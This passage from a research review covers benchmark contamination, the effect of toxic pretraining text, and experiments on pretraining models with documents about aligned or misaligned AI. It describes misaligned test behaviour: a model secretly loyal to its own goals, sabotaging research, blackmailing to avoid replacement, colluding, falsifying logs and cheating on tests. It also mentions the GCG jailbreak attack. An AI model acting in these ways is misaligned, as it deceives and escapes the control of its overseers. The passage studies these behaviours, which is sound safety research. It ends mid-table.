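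Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, treat a direct test as a measure of how ready a model is for use, and a test after identical fine-tuning as a measure of its potential. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, if there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88 per cent of model pairs instead of 76. Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted their scores afterwards, so the new rankings reflected something already present in the models. Even so, some of the agreement may come from a general ability to learn from short fine-tuning, since most of the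 benchmarks were multiple-choice tests.

Equal fine-tuning could also weaken the incentive to train for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as competitors who can put resources into raising their benchmark scores. Under ordinary testing, this competition has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it puts in. If the organisers fine-tune every model before testing it, the competition has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks the models by their underlying quality.

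The choice of fine-tuning data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. They instead use a short run of reinforcement learning. It starts with one solved example and continues on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each attempt that agrees with the majority of the model's attempts.

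Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that others had trained for reasoning had published scores 27 points higher on average than the base model's. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. This agrees with the earlier evidence that distillation can add ability.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are actually gains in test familiarity. Alternatively, a short run of reinforcement learning may have taught the base model what longer runs had taught the other versions. The two comparisons also used different settings. The initial scores came from published papers, while the later ones came from tests with a limit of about 3,000 tokens, which can penalise models that write long answers. The score after equal preparation is more useful to someone who intends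 to customise a model, while the direct score is more useful to someone who will use it as released.

### Leaked questions can fade and return

Contamination means that test questions, usually with their answers, have entered a model's training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked its effect through several training stages. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion, using 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Each model had a clean run and a contaminated run, in which the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They then applied either SFT or GRPO, the form of RLVR described earlier, using only the benchmarks' separate training questions.

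The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the leaked questions, then fell back as training continued on other text. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, they scored about the same as the clean models. After post-training, the gap reopened to more than 2 points in all but one reported comparison, and reached 4 points in the smallest model. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the models had retained the leaked information and that training on similar questions made it usable again.

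After SFT, the contaminated models regained their advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they regained it there and also had a smaller lead on two tests that had not leaked: GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and HumanEval. In mathematics, the gap between gains on the leaked questions and gains on the altered ones was wider for larger models after SFT, but narrower for them after GRPO. This suggests that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. GSMPlus is a weak test of that, however, because remembering an original question could help with its altered version. HumanEval is better evidence because its problems do not come from MBPP.

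The gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each score about 60 per cent, the 95 per cent interval that Kocyigit and Yildirim use extends about 3.7 points on either side of the measured difference. Their formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty because both models answer the same questions. However, it leaves out variation between training runs. The better evidence is that the gap appeared in nearly all the models, in both mathematics and programming.

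SFT can also have the opposite effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. SFT lowered this loss in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, left it unchanged in those that had seen 10, and raised it in those that had seen more. On problems with new numbers, SFT lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. SFT therefore taught the heavily contaminated models something general but also made them forget memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test.

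SFT reduced the advantage from heavy contamination in these models, but increased the advantage from light contamination in Kocyigit and Yildirim's. Their experiment used five copies, which is below the number at which the effect reversed in these models, but the number of copies is a poor measure of how heavy the contamination was. Ten copies of the MATH test set contain about 14 million tokens, which was 2 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.2 per cent of the largest's. Kocyigit and Yildirim's five copies were a far smaller share of 25 billion tokens, and their models had already been through full pretraining. The two studies also used different metrics, loss in one and accuracy in the other. Together they show that SFT can either reveal or erase memorised answers, but they don't establish a threshold that applies to other models. A lower test score after SFT may therefore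 mean that a model has lost memorised answers but no ability.

### What a contamination check can establish

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model writing out test questions it was not given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check for this on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, let it continue past its answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer.

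ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, 85 per cent of OpenBookQA (a science test) and 80 per cent of GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it repeated a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1 per cent of GSM8K. The researchers recalculated each model's average, counting every leaked question as wrong.

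| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment, but this does not prove that it is the weakest model. Its adjusted HumanEval score is only 3.66 per cent because it reproduced all but six of the 164 problems, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it answered about 92 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and 86 per cent of the others. It may be good at such problems anyway, or the other questions may also have been in its training data even though it did not reproduce them word for word. The check proves that test questions were in the training data, but it does not measure what the model would have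 scored without them.

Evidence from finished models is usually less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. While it worked, the model's output mentioned apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions in one music task, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions contained none. But harmony textbooks list standard vocal ranges, so the model could have produced them from general knowledge.

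Developers can search the training data instead. The *Rufus-Air* team searched its post-training data for eight-word phrases shared with the benchmarks most prone to leakage, and for passages similar in meaning. They then read the closest matches. *Rufus-Air* acknowledges that such checks cannot rule out all leakage. A search of post-training data also cannot find questions that appeared only in the base model's pretraining data.

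Finding no contamination at a single stage is weak evidence that there is none. Kocyigit and Yildirim would have found almost no inflation if they had tested only the base models. Checking only the final model can also miss contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that contamination detectable after SFT became harder to detect after reinforcement learning, while the inflated scores remained. Auditors therefore need to check after each stage and, where possible, search the training data as well.

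If a finished model recites a test question, the question entered its training at some stage, but researchers cannot tell which one from the recitation. Exposure to test questions also does not always raise the score. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, even one copy of the test set in the training data lowered the loss on its solutions, but accuracy stayed near that of models trained without the test set with up to about 10 copies and rose sharply only at around 100.

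Rewritten questions give a better estimate of the inflation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models scored no better than clean ones. Results for larger models are harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of 89 programming tasks but only 68.0 per cent of altered versions. The drop could come from leaked tasks, practice on similar tasks, or greater difficulty in the altered versions. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison model that they know has not seen the originals.

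## Toxic text in pretraining data

Many developers filter toxic text, such as insults and threats, out of their pretraining data so that the finished model will write less of it. Much of the support for this practice comes from tests of base models. In a small 2025 experiment, models pretrained on data with some toxic text were more toxic than models pretrained on data with almost none when both were tested as base models, but less toxic after post-training.

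### What filtering does to a base model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested toxicity filters on the pretraining data of models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. On C4, a large set of web pages, a threshold of 0.95 removed 2 per cent of the data and one of 0.3 removed 39 per cent.

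The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the recognition task. The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 per cent on average.

Some of that loss could come from having less text to learn from. But a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8 per cent of C4, raised question-answering scores by 1.7 per cent and gave the best recognition on every toxicity dataset, and a smaller dataset can't explain those gains. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers face a trade-off between generating less toxicity and recognising it better. They did not turn the models into assistants, so their results don't show whether the filtered models would have stayed less toxic after post-training.

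### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, started from earlier evidence that alignment training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them. They argued that if a model will keep its knowledge of toxicity, making that knowledge more distinct may help post-training act on it precisely.

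Their explanation depends on how a model stores information. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of M numbers, or a point in M-dimensional space. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model usually has more features to represent than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

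Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. They use the absolute value because a feature that points exactly opposite to another is just as closely tied to it as one that points the same way.

For example, three features in two dimensions can be spread evenly, at 60 degrees to one another, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. Alternatively, two of them can lie 20 degrees apart, with the third at 80 degrees to both. The close pair then each have an entanglement of 0.94, and the third has 0.17. If a developer tries to suppress one of the close pair by pushing the model's activations 10 units against its direction, the other member of the pair also moves by 9.4 units. The same push against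 the third feature moves each of the other two by about 1.7 units.

The Welch bound limits how well N features can avoid one another in M dimensions. Put all the dot products in an N × N table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N. At most M of them are non-zero, so their squares, which add up to the sum of all the squared entries, come to at least N²/M. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) other entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest entanglement is therefore at least

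√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)].

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. It applies to the most entangled feature. An individual feature can be well below it if the others are close together, as in the two-dimensional example.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with 4 dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 features, and varied how often four of the features appeared. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare ones started higher and fell towards that level as the researchers added more examples. The experiment shows that scarcity can make a feature more entangled than the others, but it doesn't show that abundant data makes a feature less entangled than the others.

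*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence linking frequency to clear directions in full-sized models. The paper studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A relation reliably had a simple linear representation once its pairs of terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, or 4,000 times in a 1-billion-parameter one, regardless of when in pretraining this happened. It is unknown whether toxicity, which is much broader than a single fact, follows the same rule.

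### The experiment with 4chan text

To test the idea in a language model, Li and colleagues pretrained OLMo-1B models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, which served as clean text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, until these made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the data. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained on each mixture with two random seeds.

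They did not measure entanglement in these models because it is hard to know how many features a real model represents. Instead, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), using statements about demographic groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Average accuracy was higher in the 25 per cent model than in the clean one, but only by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (the 95 per cent interval). The number of heads with especially accurate probes also rose, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

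To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to be respectful, and with activation steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes, without changing its weights. They also applied SFT on general instruction data and DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The loss in the table is on ordinary web text, so a higher value means more damage to the model's general ability.

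| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
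| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model pretrained on 10 per cent toxic text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, by 8 and 15 points. After steering, ordinary SFT or DPO, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, although the difference after SFT was only about 2 points. DPO hardly changed the clean model's ToxiGen score but lowered the other model's by 22 points.

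The benefit peaked at a moderate share of toxic text. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After SFT and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the test.

| Toxic share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
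| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The proposed mechanism does not explain why steering worked less well once the share of toxic text rose above 10 per cent. More toxic text should keep making toxicity more distinct, and the base models did keep getting better at detecting toxic text as the share rose. The model's tendency to write toxic text may eventually grow faster than the ease of suppressing it.

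### Capability costs and other explanations

Stronger steering lowers toxicity but also damages the model, so the two models should be compared at a similar loss. With medium steering, the 10 per cent model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. Its ToxiGen score was much lower, at 8.2 against 19.8, but its Real Toxicity Prompts score was slightly higher, at 14.3 against 13.3. At a similar loss, then, toxic pretraining helped only on ToxiGen, perhaps partly because the probes were trained on ToxiGen texts.

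Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the 10 per cent model's perplexity from about 14 to 25, a large loss in its ability to predict text. With DPO, the two models' losses were almost equal, so damage to the model can't explain the DPO result.

Adding toxic text did little harm to the base models' general ability. Their average on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 51 and 52 per cent. With equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2 per cent without toxic text to 32.8 with 20 per cent toxic text, then fell to 31.4 with 25 per cent. But guessing gives a score of 25 per cent on MMLU, so these models were too weak for the test to be very informative.

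Something other than toxicity may explain the difference. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. Forum posts are also more conversational than most web pages, and this variety might help a model adapt. A control group with the same amount of polite forum text would help separate these explanations. The SFT and DPO results have no error estimates. All four toxic mixtures beat the clean one on both tests, which makes chance less likely, but a 2-point difference after SFT is still weak evidence.

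Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses a model's weights to search for text that makes it comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent model. That 7.5-point difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly 10 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the experiment doesn't establish that toxic pretraining made the model harder to attack. Without steering, the rates were 80 and 82 per cent.

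Most developers face a less extreme choice than the one between C4 and 4chan, since ordinary web data already contain some toxic text. If the effect depends on the total amount of toxic text, as the thresholds for facts suggest, a large model may not need any added. The 10 per cent mixture contained roughly 2.2 billion toxic tokens, and a dataset the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would contain as many if only 0.04 per cent of it were toxic. If the effect depends on the share of toxic text instead, it could persist in larger models. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale to find out.

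### Later experiments with harmful text

The experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer to a complete post-training pipeline. They found that safety text (harmful examples with critiques) protected refusals during DPO when it came in the last window of pretraining, but not when it came earlier. Four other kinds of text in the same position, including prose about how AI models ought to behave, gave little or no protection compared with ordinary web text.

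These results support the idea that harmful examples in pretraining can make a model safer after later training. They don't show that raw toxic text would do the same, because the benefit may have come from the critiques. The importance of order also suggests a different mechanism from the one Li and colleagues propose, which depends more on the total amount of toxic text than on its position.

The two experiments also measured different kinds of safety. Both used DPO on UltraFeedback, which made the models' continuations less toxic in one experiment but made the models refuse fewer harmful requests in the other. A lower toxicity score after DPO therefore does not show that an assistant has become safer overall.

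*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also favours including harmful content with commentary. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models learned throughout pretraining to produce reflections on whether a text was safe. They classified safety better than models trained for this only in post-training. They also resisted attacks better when post-training used a matching format. In one artificial test, the reflections stopped models from inferring unsafe behaviour from safe data, while data filtering and rewriting alone did not.

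The main opposing evidence comes from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which used influence functions to find the tokens most responsible for toxicity. Influence functions estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a given output. Removing the most influential training examples, up to 10 per cent of the data, lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the data lowered it by only a third and noticeably damaged the model.

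They then kept the text but penalised the model for predicting its toxic tokens. If T is the set of those tokens, which made up at most 2 per cent of the data, training minimises

−Σ log p(xⱼ) for j not in T + λ Σ log p(xⱼ) for j in T.

The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, and the second lowers the loss when toxic tokens become less likely. With λ set to 1, the models were up to three times less toxic than models treated with DPO. Combining the penalty with alignment training reduced toxicity further. The researchers found no distinct toxicity direction inside the penalised models, so a model can have low toxicity without the clear internal representation that Li and colleagues consider useful.

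This result undermines the argument that developers should add toxic text, but it gives little support to simple filtering, because the penalised models still trained on the toxic passages and learned from them what not to write. The experiments also used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and only 1 billion distinct tokens, so they don't show whether the result holds at larger scale.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, agree that later training cannot fully suppress toxicity a model has learned, but their conclusion is the opposite of Li and colleagues'. They use a language model to rewrite toxic passages in the training data while preserving their meaning. Which approach is better depends partly on who controls the finished model. Steering works only while someone applies it, and a person who can download the weights can turn it off. In the 4chan experiment,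 that person would have the more toxic of the two base models.

A model may need pretraining examples to recognise toxicity but not to refuse to discuss a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. A model pretrained without individual medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. A model pretrained without whole medical documents did not learn to distinguish medical questions from others properly. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to detect unfamiliar terms. That would not work for toxicity, because toxic sentences often consist of ordinary words.

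In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also suspect that exposure to bad examples helps with general tendencies such as toxicity but not with precise hazardous knowledge, which filtering can remove more durably. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to alignment, reporting that adding examples of AI systems behaving well improved it more than removing discussions of misaligned AI did.

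## Pretraining on texts about aligned and misaligned AI

Science fiction, news reports and AI safety research on the web contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. Base models learn to predict these texts. Post-training then teaches a model to answer as an AI assistant, and what it has learned about AIs may affect how it behaves in that role. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training on texts about misaligned AIs (those that act against the intentions of the people they work for) makes a model more misaligned.

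A simple way to write the idea is

P(misaligned action | assistant) = Σ P(character | assistant) × P(misaligned action | character),

where the sum runs over the kinds of character that the model has learned to imitate. Suppose that a base model prompted as an AI assistant writes as a trustworthy character 60 per cent of the time and as a scheming one 40 per cent, and that these characters choose the misaligned action 5 and 95 per cent of the time. The model then chooses it 41 per cent of the time. More texts about trustworthy AIs should raise the weight of the trustworthy character. Post-training can change the weights too, but mainly through examples in which the two characters would behave differently. Both would solve an equation correctly, so training on equations should leave the weights about the same.

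Some earlier results support the hypothesis. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites experiments in which documents stating that language models often cheat to earn rewards made models cheat more, and documents stating the opposite made them cheat less. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in those cases the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

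### Four models that differed in what they read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026 by a team led by Geodesic Research, was the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. It left this data unchanged for the unfiltered model. For the filtered model, it used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, about 9 per cent of the total, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. It trained the other two models on the unfiltered data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

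The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, a model designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources and 1,503 from textbooks. For every article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the misaligned option, and about as many in which it chose the aligned one. They wrote none for the textbook questions, which therefore test whether the effect spreads to new scenarios. The team asked each question in eight versions, combining each of four layouts with both orders of the options.

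All four models then went through the same SFT on about 2 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. "HHH" means that a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Article, base | Article, finished | Article, finished, HHH | Textbook, base | Textbook, finished | Textbook, finished, HHH |
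|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Aligned documents | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

The base models' results mostly fit the hypothesis. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment, and adding aligned documents lowered it much further, even on the textbook questions. Adding misaligned documents raised misalignment by 6 points on the article questions but made almost no difference on the textbook ones.

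After post-training, most of the benefit of filtering disappeared. The aligned documents still helped, although the lead over the unfiltered model shrank from 35.5 points to 21.7 without a system prompt.

The model trained on misaligned documents was the worst of the four base models, but after post-training it was better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. On the article questions, it went from 6.1 points worse than the unfiltered model to 8 points better without a system prompt and 12.6 points better with the HHH prompt. The reversal against the filtered model was larger, from 19.9 points worse to 3.9 points better without a system prompt. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model and the model trained on misaligned documents were level before post-training, so the 10-point difference between them afterward is a delayed effect.

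This reversal is hard to explain by a change of test, because the team used the same questions at both stages and had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the base models would know the format. The base-model prompts also told the model that it was an AI. When the post-trained models were given the closest equivalent prompt, "You are an AI assistant", the gap was even wider, at 41.0 per cent for the unfiltered model and 26.8 per cent for the one trained with misaligned documents.

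### The same documents added late

The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the experiment with 4chan text. If any exposure before post-training were enough, documents added late should help too. The team tested this with more models that started from the unfiltered model's training. Some received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others received them in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards, half of which were synthetic. The results on the article questions follow.

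| Documents and when the team added them | Base | Finished | Finished, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, in midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, in midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

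In base models, documents added later in training had a larger effect, both toward alignment and toward misalignment, even though models trained on them only late saw about 500 million synthetic tokens and the others saw 5.5 billion. After post-training, the order was less clear. Aligned documents worked best when they were included throughout training, but adding them after midtraining was almost as effective, and adding them during midtraining was the least effective. A developer deciding when to add aligned documents would therefore choose a different time if they used the base models' scores instead of the post-trained models' scores.

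Adding misaligned documents only late in training left the finished model about 10 points worse than the model trained on unfiltered data, so the reversal occurred only when these documents were included throughout pretraining. The experiment cannot show whether the timing or the larger number of documents caused the reversal.

This result may also have been a quirk of one training run. Among the other models with unfiltered data and no aligned documents, those with higher base scores also had higher final scores. Interpolating between the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents in midtraining gives a final score of about 37.5 for a base score of 50.8, but the model with that base score ended at 26.9. Its misalignment had also fallen sharply in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The team found no clear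 explanation for this drop.

The team trained each model only once because a full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Its error estimates, of about 1 or 2 points, cover variation between versions of the questions but not between training runs. The large benefit of aligned documents appeared in many related models, so it's unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the evidence for the reversal is much weaker.

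The documents also closely matched the test. A model trained on thousands of documents about each article scenario could learn which option an AI usually picks there without becoming more trustworthy in general. The textbook questions reduce this concern, but they had the same author, the same format and similar subjects. In another experiment, fictional stories about good AIs helped much less than the matched documents. On personality questions, which resembled the documents less, post-training removed most of the differences between models.

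Fuller training might also have the same effect without special documents. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model, chose the misaligned option on 7.7 per cent of the article questions with the HHH prompt, compared with 9.3 per cent for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Training on aligned documents was also accompanied by an average drop of 2 to 4 points across seven capability benchmarks.

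### Testing further from the training data

How closely a test resembles the training data can affect the measured difference between two models as much as the training stage at which they are tested. *Alignment Pretraining* mostly varied the stage and kept its tests similar to the synthetic documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a much wider range of tests.

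The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the Geodesic team's aligned documents and another on the same amount of its misaligned documents, and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three with SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The finished models had similar general capabilities.

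On the Geodesic team's own questions, the finished models trained on aligned documents did best and those trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions.

The order largely disappeared in seven chat tests, which measured, for example, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tests whether a model will blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult choices affecting human well-being.

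The agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks, were even less like the documents. They included chances to break rules secretly and programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on the aligned documents did best in tests of collusion and falsifying logs, but worst in one about checking long documents.

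OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning post-training. But the models still differed on the nearby questions after the same post-training, so the training stage alone cannot explain the results. The documents may never have influenced behaviour much in the more distant tests.

On every chat test, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as models trained on neither. Training on text about alignment may therefore have mattered more than whether the AIs in the text behaved well. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document made alignment failures more salient, which could help reinforcement learning teach better behaviour. They say the documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests. A third copy trained on the same amount of neutral text would have shown whether any extra training had the same effect.

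### Reflections from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found lasting effects with a different kind of text. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant, and had a language model comment on ordinary web documents in the first person according to those principles. They inserted these short reflections into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, each after a special token marking the assistant's voice. The reflections made up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens.

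Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One group of models saw reflections from the beginning, and another saw them only in midtraining, which here means the final part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. Both groups trained on the same reflections and other text, so this comparison separates the effects of timing and amount better than the Geodesic team's did. Another model saw reflections in both periods. Two comparison models saw none, and one of them trained on data with harmful documents filtered out.

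All the models then received SFT on 300,000 conversations in which the answers also contained first-person reflections based on the constitution. The researchers tested how well the models followed the constitution, how often they chose risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, and how often they complied with harmful requests under attack.

Adding reflections early gave the best results on the constitution and the dilemmas. Adding them only in midtraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas, but it helped the model resist attacks at least as well as adding them early did. The best time to add alignment data therefore depended on which kind of safety the researchers measured.

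In the dilemmas, early reflections had an advantage over late ones of about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only two scales and both model size and training data differ between them. Still, running only the smaller experiment would have missed most of the effect.

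To see whether more safety training would remove the advantage, Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in SFT from 0 to 60 per cent. The models with early reflections stayed ahead on the constitution and the dilemmas at every share tested. More safety examples made all the models harder to attack but barely changed those two results. The lead in values also remained after further training on chemistry, although all the models became easier to attack.

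But these gains depended on post-training that matched the reflections. When the researchers instead used the original answers to the same SFT prompts, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. Post-training has to link the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, which they call persona binding.

They also tested this link by removing every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model with early reflections still cited the missing articles about 21 per cent as often as it did after full SFT, while the ordinary model never cited them, so some of what the assistant said had come from pretraining. But a model can cite a principle without following it, and the main tests of values compared the probabilities of fixed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. The study also stopped at SFT, so it doesn't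 show whether the effects would survive reinforcement learning.

### What could explain the different results

The three experiments changed several things at once.

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | about the size of o4-mini | 3 billion parameters |
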